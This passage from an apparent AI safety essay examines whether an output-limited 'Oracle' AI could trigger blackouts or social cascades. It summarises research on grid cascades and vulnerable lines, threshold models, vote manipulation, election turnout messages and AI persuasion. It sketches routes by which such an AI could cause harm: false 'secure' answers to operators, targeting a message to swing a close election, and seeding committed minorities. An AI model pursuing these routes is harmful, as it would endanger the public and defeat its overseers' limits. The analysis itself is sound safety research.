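If grids are critical systems, blackouts should have no typical size. *Evidence for self-organized criticality in a time series of electric power system blackouts* (Carreras, Newman, Dobson and Poole, 2004) tested this against 427 North American blackouts over 15 years, an average of one every 13 days. The sizes of large blackouts approximately followed a power law, and the record as a whole resembled one from a sandpile model.

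In *Power-law distributions in empirical data* (2009), Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (a different Newman) estimated a power-law exponent of about 2.3 for the number of customers who lose power in a blackout. With that exponent, blackouts of at least a given large size are about 20 times as common as blackouts at least ten times that size. If the law held over the whole range, blackouts affecting one million to ten million customers would cause about half as much disruption in total as those affecting 100,000 to one million. Planners therefore cannot dismiss the largest blackouts just because they are rare.

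*Complex systems analysis of series of blackouts* (Dobson, Carreras and colleagues, 2007) explains why a grid might drift toward a critical point, where large blackouts start to become much more likely. Demand grows, and companies have a financial reason to use existing lines as fully as possible, so safety margins slowly shrink. Blackouts then become more common, and engineers respond by strengthening the parts that failed. This restores some of the margin, until growing demand uses it up again. In a computer model with these two opposing pressures, the grid settled near the critical point. The results also suggest that some ways of preventing small blackouts could eventually increase the risk of large ones, much as suppressing small avalanches can in a sandpile.

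This account is plausible, but the statistics do not prove it. Clauset and colleagues analyzed 211 blackouts, of which only about 59 were large enough for their power law to apply, and other distributions fitted about as well. Even if the power law is real, it can have a different cause. The physicist Jean Carlson and the engineer John Doyle showed in 1999 that a system designed to withstand common disturbances at low cost can have failures of widely varying sizes without being critical. Such a system handles the failures its designers expected but copes badly with others. That description fits the 2025 blackout at least as well as the sandpile model does.

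The drift also depends on decisions that people can change. Unlike a sandpile, a grid has regulators, who can require larger margins before a blackout happens. The single-failure rule also matters to someone looking for a trigger, because a grid may be near a critical point on average over many years and still be able to survive any single failure on almost every day.

### A small set of vulnerable lines

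Statistics on blackout sizes do not show which disturbances will spread. *Small vulnerable sets determine large network cascades in power grids* (Yang, Nishikawa and Motter, 2017) studies this by simulating the grids that serve the United States and southern Canada, which have more than 100,000 lines. The simulation used 46 detailed snapshots of the grids from between 2008 and 2013, covering different seasons and levels of demand.

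Each simulation began by removing three lines at random. The program recalculated how power would flow through the rest, worked out how much each line would heat up, and disconnected the first one to overheat. It repeated these steps until no more lines overheated. If the grid split into separate parts, the program adjusted supply and demand in each. Yang and colleagues compared the resulting cascades with real outage records and found that their sizes were realistic.

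In the simulations, some lines failed themselves, mainly because of overloads, while others lost power only because other lines had failed. The second kind was nearly four times as common, but only the first kind spread the cascade. Across all the simulations, only 10.8 per cent of the network's connections ever failed from overload, and 2.2 per cent of all connections accounted for about 85 per cent of these failures.

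The share was smaller still under any one set of conditions. Yang and colleagues called a line vulnerable if they could be confident that it had more than a one in 2,000 chance of failing in this way per simulation. On average, 48 of the 7,637 lines in Texas (about 0.6 per cent) and 81 of the 20,397 lines in the western grid (0.4 per cent) were vulnerable. Large cascades were more likely when the first failures happened near one another and near the vulnerable lines.

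These results could help protect a grid, because strengthening a few lines might prevent many cascades. But Yang and colleagues warn that strengthening some lines could make others vulnerable. Lines also tend to fail in groups. In *Vulnerability and co-susceptibility determine the size of network cascades* (2017), the same researchers found that these groups can be surprisingly large.

An attacker would need more than a short list of lines, because the vulnerable lines changed with the grid's condition. Some lines appeared repeatedly, but few were vulnerable under every set of conditions. The average size of a cascade varied by a factor of 10 to 100 between sets of conditions, so the same three failures might do nothing one day and cause a large blackout on another. The simulation also used a simplified calculation that treats voltage as constant, so it could not have produced the 2025 blackout,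 in which rising voltage spread the failures.

### What an AI would need to know

The AI would need a description of the grid to make predictions like these. Yang and colleagues got theirs from an American regulator under a non-disclosure agreement, and the maps in their article do not identify the places shown. Their data were also years old when they published. Data that old can reveal general patterns but would be of little help in predicting the effects of a failure on the current grid.

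Even the people who run a grid may lack current information. North Macedonia had a nationwide blackout on 18 May 2025, three weeks after the one in Spain and Portugal. The final report (ENTSO-E, 2026) again identified excessive voltage as the cause. A regional centre had already judged the grid secure, although its analysis also predicted voltages above the permitted range. According to AEA, an Albanian energy association, the national operator had not supplied a model for that day, so the centre used one from five days earlier.

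Some of the relevant facts may not be recorded anywhere. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Final blackout report by European operators*, Miguel de Simón Martín of the University of León explains that the expert panel could not determine exactly when some generators disconnected, because their owners keep no record of it. Operators also had no live information about many small solar installations. A more intelligent AI could infer some of this missing information, but it could not work out every device's settings without more data.

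Predicting that a grid is in danger is easier than predicting exactly how it will collapse. An AI with good access to a control room's data might notice the grid's safety margin shrinking well before the operators did. That knowledge would help prevent a blackout, but the AI would also need it to help cause one.

### Acting through an operator

A narrow-output AI cannot disconnect power lines itself. About 36 bits are enough to identify any three of the 7,637 lines in Texas, but the AI can affect the grid only if an operator, a manager or a regulator acts on its answer. Its influence depends on what they ask.

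The events of 2003 suggest that the most dangerous answer could be a false reassurance. Suppose operators ask an Oracle every half hour whether the grid is secure, and rely on it instead of watching other instruments. If lines begin to fail and the Oracle still answers yes, the operators are in the same position as those in Ohio whose alarms had stopped. The Oracle would not have caused the first failures, but it could allow them to become a blackout by withholding a warning, which takes only one bit.

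The earlier test of supposing that the Oracle always gives the same answer works well here. An Oracle that always answers "secure" amounts to a broken alarm. This adds little danger if the operators still have working alarms and separate calculations. But if the Oracle has replaced them, the constant answer is already dangerous, and limiting the Oracle to one bit does not help.

The single-message limit is more reassuring for a routine question whose answer makes little difference, because a yes-or-no answer can at most double that day's small chance of a major blackout. An Oracle that people consult daily could wait for a day when the grid's margins were thin, but it would have to recognise that day, and the operators would have to ask it a question whose answer mattered then.

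In the 2025 collapse, nobody could have asked an Oracle a question, read the answer and acted on it in the half minute after the first large disconnection. Advice would have mattered more in the preceding hours, when operators were deciding how to calm the swings in power, or in the preceding years. If regulators had asked an Oracle whether to approve the new voltage rules and it had said no, that one bit could have left the grid vulnerable for much longer. The Oracle would not have needed to forecast any particular day, but it would have had no control over whether or when a blackout came, and other experts would have had plenty of time to disagree.

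### Extent, consequences and restoration

Causing a blackout somewhere is much easier than choosing who loses power. In 2003, the failures began in Ohio and spread as far as New York and Ontario, but most of the Eastern Interconnection kept running. In 2025, nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power, while France was barely affected because the lines across the border disconnected. These boundaries depended on how power was flowing at the time and on thousands of automatic devices. The expert panel needed ten months to reconstruct the events, even with the records available. An AI trying to black out one city but not its neighbour would have to predict much of the same kind of sequence in advance, from poorer data.

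An AI whose goal did not depend on which places lost power would avoid this problem. It also would not need to predict the consequences in detail, since any large blackout stops trains, shuts businesses and endangers people who depend on electrical equipment. The harm depends partly on the weather and backup supplies, and most of all on how long the power is off.

After a complete blackout, a grid does not restart by itself, because most power stations need outside electricity to start. Engineers begin with stations that can start alone, often hydroelectric ones, and use each to supply a small area. They add more stations and customers a few at a time, then synchronise neighbouring areas and connect them. Frequency is harder to control during this process, because connecting even one town is a large change in load for a small grid.

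The restoration plan worked in 2025, but the expert panel found that engineers had trouble starting some generators and keeping some areas stable, as de Simón Martín told Science Media Centre Spain. The EU's energy regulator, ACER, noted in *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) that hydroelectric stations and the connections to France and Morocco helped to restore supply. France and Morocco could help because their own grids were still running. Ontario's recovery in 2003 took much longer, with rolling blackouts for more than a week after a cascade that lasted only minutes.

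## Social cascades

People often decide what to do partly by watching others, so one person's choice can set off many more. In simple models of a crowd, changing one person's mind can determine whether everyone joins in. In experiments with people, one vote or one message usually shifts behaviour only slightly. The larger changes came from messages that reached millions of people, or from groups that kept repeating the same choice.

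### A crowd of 100 people

The standard model comes from *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978), which describes 100 people in a square where a riot might start. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, one has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, and the person with threshold 1 joins in. With two people rioting, the person with threshold 2 joins, and eventually all 100 riot.

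Suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be second, so the riot ends with one rioter. Granovetter points out that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds are almost identical.

The general rule is

r(t + 1) = F(r(t)),

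where r(t) is the share of people rioting at step t and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower. The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Granovetter also tried thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he widened the curve, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. When the standard deviation passed about 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100, although the average threshold had not changed.

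In this model, starting a riot is much easier than controlling one. In the crowd with only one rioter, an AI could restart the riot by persuading any one of the other 99 people to join. With two people rioting, anyone with threshold 2 would join, and everyone else would follow. The AI would not need to know anybody's threshold. But to stop the first crowd's riot at exactly 40 people, the AI would have to keep the person with threshold 40 from joining. Naming that person takes only about seven bits, but the AI would have to know who that person was.

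Crowds also vary by chance. Granovetter considered random crowds of 100 drawn from a city where thresholds are spread evenly, as in the first crowd. About 37 per cent of these crowds would contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14 per cent would contain one such person but nobody with threshold 1. About half the crowds would therefore produce at most one rioter. Friendships add to the uncertainty. When Granovetter simulated the first crowd with friends having more influence than strangers, it usually produced one rioter instead of 100.

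Real people do not follow exact thresholds either. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, replaced each fixed threshold with a probability of taking part:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(m(T − L))).

T is the person's threshold, L is the percentage of the group already taking part, and m sets how closely people keep to their thresholds. At m = 0.2, people act against their thresholds about 3 per cent of the time on average. At that value, someone with threshold 2 has about a 45 per cent chance of joining at each step when there is only one rioter, so the missing person with threshold 1 hardly matters.

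Macy and Evtushenko found that this small amount of randomness removed most of the unpredictability in Granovetter's model. It could also start a cascade in a group with too few people willing to go first, especially if the group was large. Randomness would make precise control harder for an AI. Keeping out the person with threshold 40 would no longer stop the riot, because the person with threshold 41 might join slightly early.

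### Networks and influential people

Most people see only a small part of any crowd. In *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (Watts, 2002), each person watches a few neighbours and joins when a set fraction of them have joined. Suppose that fraction is 18 per cent. Someone with five neighbours joins as soon as one does, since one in five is 20 per cent, but someone with six waits for two. Watts calls a person "vulnerable" if one neighbour is enough.

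One person can set off a cascade across the whole network only if the vulnerable people form a connected group that extends throughout it. On a random network, this happens when

Σ k(k − 1)ρₖpₖ > z,

where pₖ is the share of people with k neighbours, ρₖ is the chance that such a person is vulnerable, and z is the average number of neighbours. Dividing the left side by z gives a branching ratio like the one for sandpiles, and the condition is that this ratio exceeds one. With a threshold of 0.18, the ratio is about 1.9 if people have three neighbours on average and 0.3 if they have eight. If people have too few neighbours, the network falls into separate pieces. If they have too many, one person's example counts for too little.

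In Watts's simulations of 10,000 people with this threshold, very large cascades occurred when people had between about one and six neighbours on average. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) gives a simpler approximate range, from 1 to 1/threshold, which is about 5.6 here.

Near the lower end of the range, cascade sizes follow a power law, as they roughly do in the sandpile model. Near the upper end, almost every cascade stops at once, but a rare one reaches nearly everybody. Watts ran 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 people with an average of 6.14 neighbours, and only one trial produced such a cascade. A network like this looks completely stable until the cascade happens, so designers who judged an Oracle's possible answers by their past effects might miss a serious danger. However, the Oracle could exploit such a network only if it knew who watches whom and how easily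 each person changes their mind.

A well-connected person may be a better trigger. Watts estimates the chance that someone with k neighbours starts a large cascade as

1 − (1 − S)ᵏ,

where S is the share of people in the largest connected group of vulnerable people. If S is 1 per cent, someone with six neighbours has about a 6 per cent chance and someone with 20 has about 18 per cent. In dense random networks, though, most people have a fairly similar number of neighbours, so ordinary people start most of the large cascades simply because there are more of them.

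In most of the simulations in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation* (Watts and Dodds, 2007), highly influential people were only modestly better than average at starting large cascades. Having enough easily influenced people to pass the change on mattered more. Watts and Dodds compared this to a forest fire, whose size depends much more on the state of the forest than on the spark. Their evidence came from models, and they found some conditions in which influential people mattered more. But if they are broadly right, an AI would gain more from knowing when many people are ready to change their minds than from naming the right celebrity.

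### Songs, votes and early popularity

In *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) tested how much people copy one another by running the same market several times. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers divided the others at random among eight "worlds" and also showed them how many earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. All the counts began at zero.

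Popular songs became more popular in these worlds than in the independent group, and different songs succeeded in different worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment that listed the songs in order of popularity. The independent group's favorite songs rarely did badly and its least favorite rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Watts later gave the example of a song that ranked 26th in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another.

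Salganik and colleagues concluded that no amount of skill or information would remove this unpredictability. This is reasonable for a forecast made before anyone has chosen a song, because very similar groups of people made different songs hits when given the same selection. But someone who can change the download counts does not need such a forecast.

*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up experiment with 12,207 participants, tested this by reversing the songs' apparent popularity. For most songs the false popularity became real over time, but the very best songs eventually recovered. Naming one of 48 songs takes less than six bits, so an Oracle that chose which song to put at the top could have considerable influence on sales with very little output. It would have less power to make a bad song a lasting success.

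Even one false vote can have a measurable effect. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor studied 101,281 comments on a news-sharing website over five months for *Social influence bias* (2013). As each comment appeared, they gave it an up-vote, a down-vote or, in most cases, no vote. According to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*, the next person to see an up-voted comment was 32 per cent more likely to vote for it, and its final rating was 25 per cent higher on average. The effect appeared for stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not for those about economics, information technology or general news.

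A false down-vote attracted more down-votes, but it also led other people to correct it. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that the two reactions cancelled out in the long run. Readers corrected the false votes much as traders correct prices after a false headline, but without a financial incentive.

Correction does not always happen. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) reported similar experiments on Reddit with 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments. They added one random vote to about two-thirds of them, after a delay of up to an hour, and checked the scores four days later. The table compares the average changes in final scores.

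| Experiment | One early up-vote | One early down-vote |
|---|---:|---:|
| News-site comments (Muchnik and colleagues) | +25% | No clear change |
| Reddit posts (Glenski and Weninger) | +11% | −5% |
| Reddit comments (Glenski and Weninger) | No clear change | −37% |

The websites' designs may explain part of the difference. Reddit moves low-scoring comments down the page and by default displays only the top 200, so an early down-vote can hide a comment from people who might have corrected its score. The Reddit averages are also uncertain, because a few posts and comments receive very high scores while most receive very low ones. Glenski and Weninger estimate that an early up-vote made a post 24.6 per cent more likely to reach a score of 2,000, but this is a relative increase in a small chance.

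Hiding early votes for a while may not solve the problem. *Beyond the Stars* (2026) describes an online experiment with two types of consumer who had different tastes. Ratings did not change average earnings, but the type that early ratings happened to favour gained at the other's expense. Delaying the ratings did not help, but separate ratings for each type did.

In all these experiments, the input was tiny in both bits and amplitude, and the effects were mostly modest too.

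### Sixty-one million voters

Facebook provides the best-known example of a short message with a large total effect. On the day of the American congressional elections in November 2010, 61 million adult users unknowingly took part in an experiment. National Geographic's *A 61-million-person experiment on Facebook* reports that 98 per cent of them saw a message at the top of the page encouraging them to vote, with pictures of friends who had already reported voting. Another 1 per cent saw the message without the pictures, and the remaining 1 per cent saw no message.

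The researchers matched about six million users to public voting records and published their results in 2012. They estimated that about 60,000 people voted because they saw the message, and another 280,000 because their friends had seen it. The version without friends' pictures had no measurable effect on turnout, which suggests that the friends' example mattered more than the reminder.

In *Social influence and political mobilization* (2017), Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and matched about 15 million users to voting records from 13 states. Seeing the message both at the top of the page and in friends' posts raised turnout by about 0.24 percentage points, or one extra voter for every 420 people, though the true effect could plausibly be from 0.03 to 0.44 points. Having a close friend assigned to see the message at the top of the page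 raised a person's own turnout by about 0.10 points. Since people had about five close friends on average, Jones and colleagues estimated that each person the message persuaded to vote led about two others to vote. The total was about 270,000 extra votes.

Go-vote reminders can also make people more aware of an election. In 2026, *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* showed reminders to 267 people in a simulated Facebook. The number who had heard of a coming special election rose from 55 to 131, while in a control group of the same size it rose from 44 to 50. The increase shows that the reminders got people's attention, which is easier than getting them to vote.

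Deciding whether to show everyone the same message takes one bit. Facebook amplified that bit by putting the message on tens of millions of screens. If the company had asked an Oracle whether to show it, a "yes" would have added hundreds of thousands of votes, but the Oracle would not have chosen who cast them. To change who wins, someone would have to show the message mainly to one side's supporters in a close election. The 2000 presidential election was decided by 537 votes in Florida. At the 2012 rate, showing the message to about 220,000 of the losing candidate's supporters would have produced 537 extra votes, not counting any from their friends. An Oracle could name the state in six bits, but it would have to know beforehand that the result would be so close, and someone at the company would have to be willing to target the message this way.

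### Overturning a convention

A group that agrees on a convention is harder to move, because anyone who departs from it alone is worse off. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) measured how many people it takes to change a convention. They recruited 194 people and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, participants met in pairs, looked at a photograph of a face and each suggested a name for it. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if the names differed. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added people who always used a different one.

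When this committed minority made up less than about a quarter of the group, the old name survived. At about a quarter, most of the others switched to the new name. In one case, a single extra person made the difference between failure and success, as in Granovetter's crowd. Centola and colleagues expected the threshold to vary with the setting. People also care much more about their language or religion than about the name of a face in a photograph.

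Language models can behave similarly. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had groups of AI agents play the same kind of naming game. The agents remembered only their own recent rounds, yet each group agreed on a name without central instruction. A committed minority could then replace that name, but how large the minority had to be varied widely with the underlying model and the name already adopted. The finding matters more as companies deploy agents that interact, because someone who controls a few of them might change what the rest do.

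Both experiments required a lot of repetition. In a group of 24 people, about six had to use the new name round after round. Their message carried few bits because it was always the same name. The effect came from the number of people repeating it, which is closer to amplitude than to bandwidth.

An Oracle with many users could create a committed minority with a single answer if a quarter of a community followed it regardless of what their neighbours did. Limiting the answer's length would not prevent this, so designers would also have to consider how many people were likely to follow it.

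### Predicting which cascades will grow

Most attempts to start a cascade online fail. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) followed 74 million links that 1.6 million Twitter users posted over two months. Counting the original post and every later post that seemed to result from it, the average cascade contained 1.14 posts and the median contained one, so a typical link did not spread at all. If every link spread in the same way, an average of 1.14 would correspond to a branching ratio of about 0.12, far below the critical value of one.

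A few links spread widely, mostly from users who had many followers and had started large cascades before. However, Bakshy and colleagues could not reliably predict which particular user or link would succeed. They suggested that marketers approach many potential influencers rather than look for the best one. That strategy is useful to someone with a large budget but poorly suited to an AI that can send only one short message.

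In *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* (2016), Martin, Hofman and colleagues studied how much better such predictions could become. Even with extensive data on users and content, they could explain less than half of the variation in cascade sizes on Twitter. Most of that predictive power came from how well the same user's earlier posts had spread. They then simulated cascades in which the forecaster knew exactly how likely each post was to spread. The forecasts were still imperfect because identical posts reached different numbers of people by chance. Small errors in estimating how likely each post was to spread made the forecasts considerably worse.

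An AI with far more information could probably improve on the Twitter forecasts, but these simulations suggest that some of the uncertainty would remain. That uncertainty would be a serious obstacle to a plan that relied on one particular message becoming popular.

The obstacle is smaller for someone who can watch a cascade develop. In *Can cascades be predicted?* (2014), Cheng, Adamic and colleagues studied photographs that people shared on Facebook. Using data from the start of a cascade, their program predicted with nearly 80 per cent accuracy whether it would double in size, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Someone with many messages could therefore try them all, see which ones began to spread and promote those. This is feedback control, which requires many attempts and continuing access to the results, so an Oracle that gives one answer a day has little opportunity to do it.

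### Persuasion by AI

The clearest evidence of AI influence comes from long conversations. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Each participant gave an opinion on one of 707 political issues before and after discussing it with a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations were 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a written message of about 200 words. More than a third of the immediate effect remained a month later, without continual correction.

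Training a model to persuade increased its persuasive effect by up to 51 per cent, and changing its instructions increased it by up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the argument to personal details about the participant helped much less. The most persuasive models tended to make the largest number of factual claims, but those claims were less accurate.

If an AI persuades mainly through facts and arguments, limiting its output should greatly reduce its ability to persuade. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that ordinary English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, the 200-word message contains about a thousand bits and a conversation several thousand. If an Oracle chooses its answers from a list of 1,024 possibilities, each answer carries at most ten bits. Such an answer may still persuade people who already trust the Oracle, as a false headline persuades traders,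 but the Oracle cannot win trust by arguing.

Someone can also use an AI to run many accounts. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly used AI accounts to post more than a thousand comments on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. In some comments, the AI pretended to have relevant personal experiences. The researchers reported in a draft that the AI comments changed people's minds three to six times as often as ordinary users' comments. They decided not to publish the results after users learned of the experiment and objected. The forum's members had asked for opposing arguments, so the same comments might have been much less effective elsewhere.

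Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that large groups of AI accounts could keep consistent identities, join real communities, test different messages and make a fringe opinion look widely shared. Their warning combines several effects that each have separate evidence, including the effects of early votes, committed minorities and long conversations. It is less certain how well these effects would work together, because real users and platforms would respond. A swarm also needs thousands of messages and frequent feedback, so it is the opposite of a narrow-output AI.

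### Chaos in the brain

AI Impacts gives a reason to doubt that even an AI with unlimited output could manipulate people at will. Such an AI could simulate someone's brain, try many remarks on the simulation and choose the one that worked best. But if the brain is chaotic, the simulation and the person would soon behave differently, so that remark might fail on the real person.

The evidence for chaos is good for parts of the nervous system but unclear for the whole brain. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) reviews experiments on single neurons, small networks and sense organs, many of which found chaos in some conditions. For example, the human retina responds the same way to each flash of a slowly flashing light. Above nine flashes a second, it alternates between two responses, and above 15 its response becomes chaotic. Recordings of normal whole-brain activity are hard to interpret because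 chaos with many variables looks much like noise. The chaos is clearer during an epileptic seizure, when uncertainty about the brain's state grows by one bit every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

If small disturbances in a brain grow as fast as they do during a seizure, the data-rate theorem implies that holding the brain on an exact course would take at least two to three bits a second, or more than 170,000 bits a day. AI Impacts adds that some corrections might have to be made at microscopic locations inside the brain, which no spoken or written message could reach. It concludes that nobody can completely predict or control a brain.

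This is a strong argument against complete control, but manipulation rarely requires it. A commenter on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* replies that people are easy to manipulate and that many ordinary people are already good at it. Swindlers don't need to know which neurons will fire, because they know that lonely people value attention and frightened people act quickly, and they can try someone else if the first attempt fails. Similarly, the Facebook researchers could measure their message's average effect across millions of people without knowing which individuals it would persuade.

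Chaos may not even make individual reactions unpredictable. In experiments on rabbits that AI Impacts describes, the part of the brain that processes smells was chaotic until the animal smelled something familiar. Activity there then became periodic and seemed to follow an unstable orbit already present in the chaos, with a different orbit for each familiar smell. An ordinary outside input can therefore make a chaotic part of the brain more predictable, even if no one has measured its exact state first.

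AI Impacts acknowledges that it has not checked its claim against the most effective brainwashing people have achieved. The experiments on AI persuasion partly test the claim. They found real changes in opinion, some lasting weeks, but nothing close to control over what a particular person believes. Neither these experiments nor chaos alone can establish how much better at persuasion a more capable AI could become.

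An Oracle that can say only yes or no can most easily influence someone who has almost made up their mind. If a general asks whether to attack and intends to follow the answer, the Oracle needs to know only what the general will do after each answer, not how the general's brain works. The general may already have told it what they will do.
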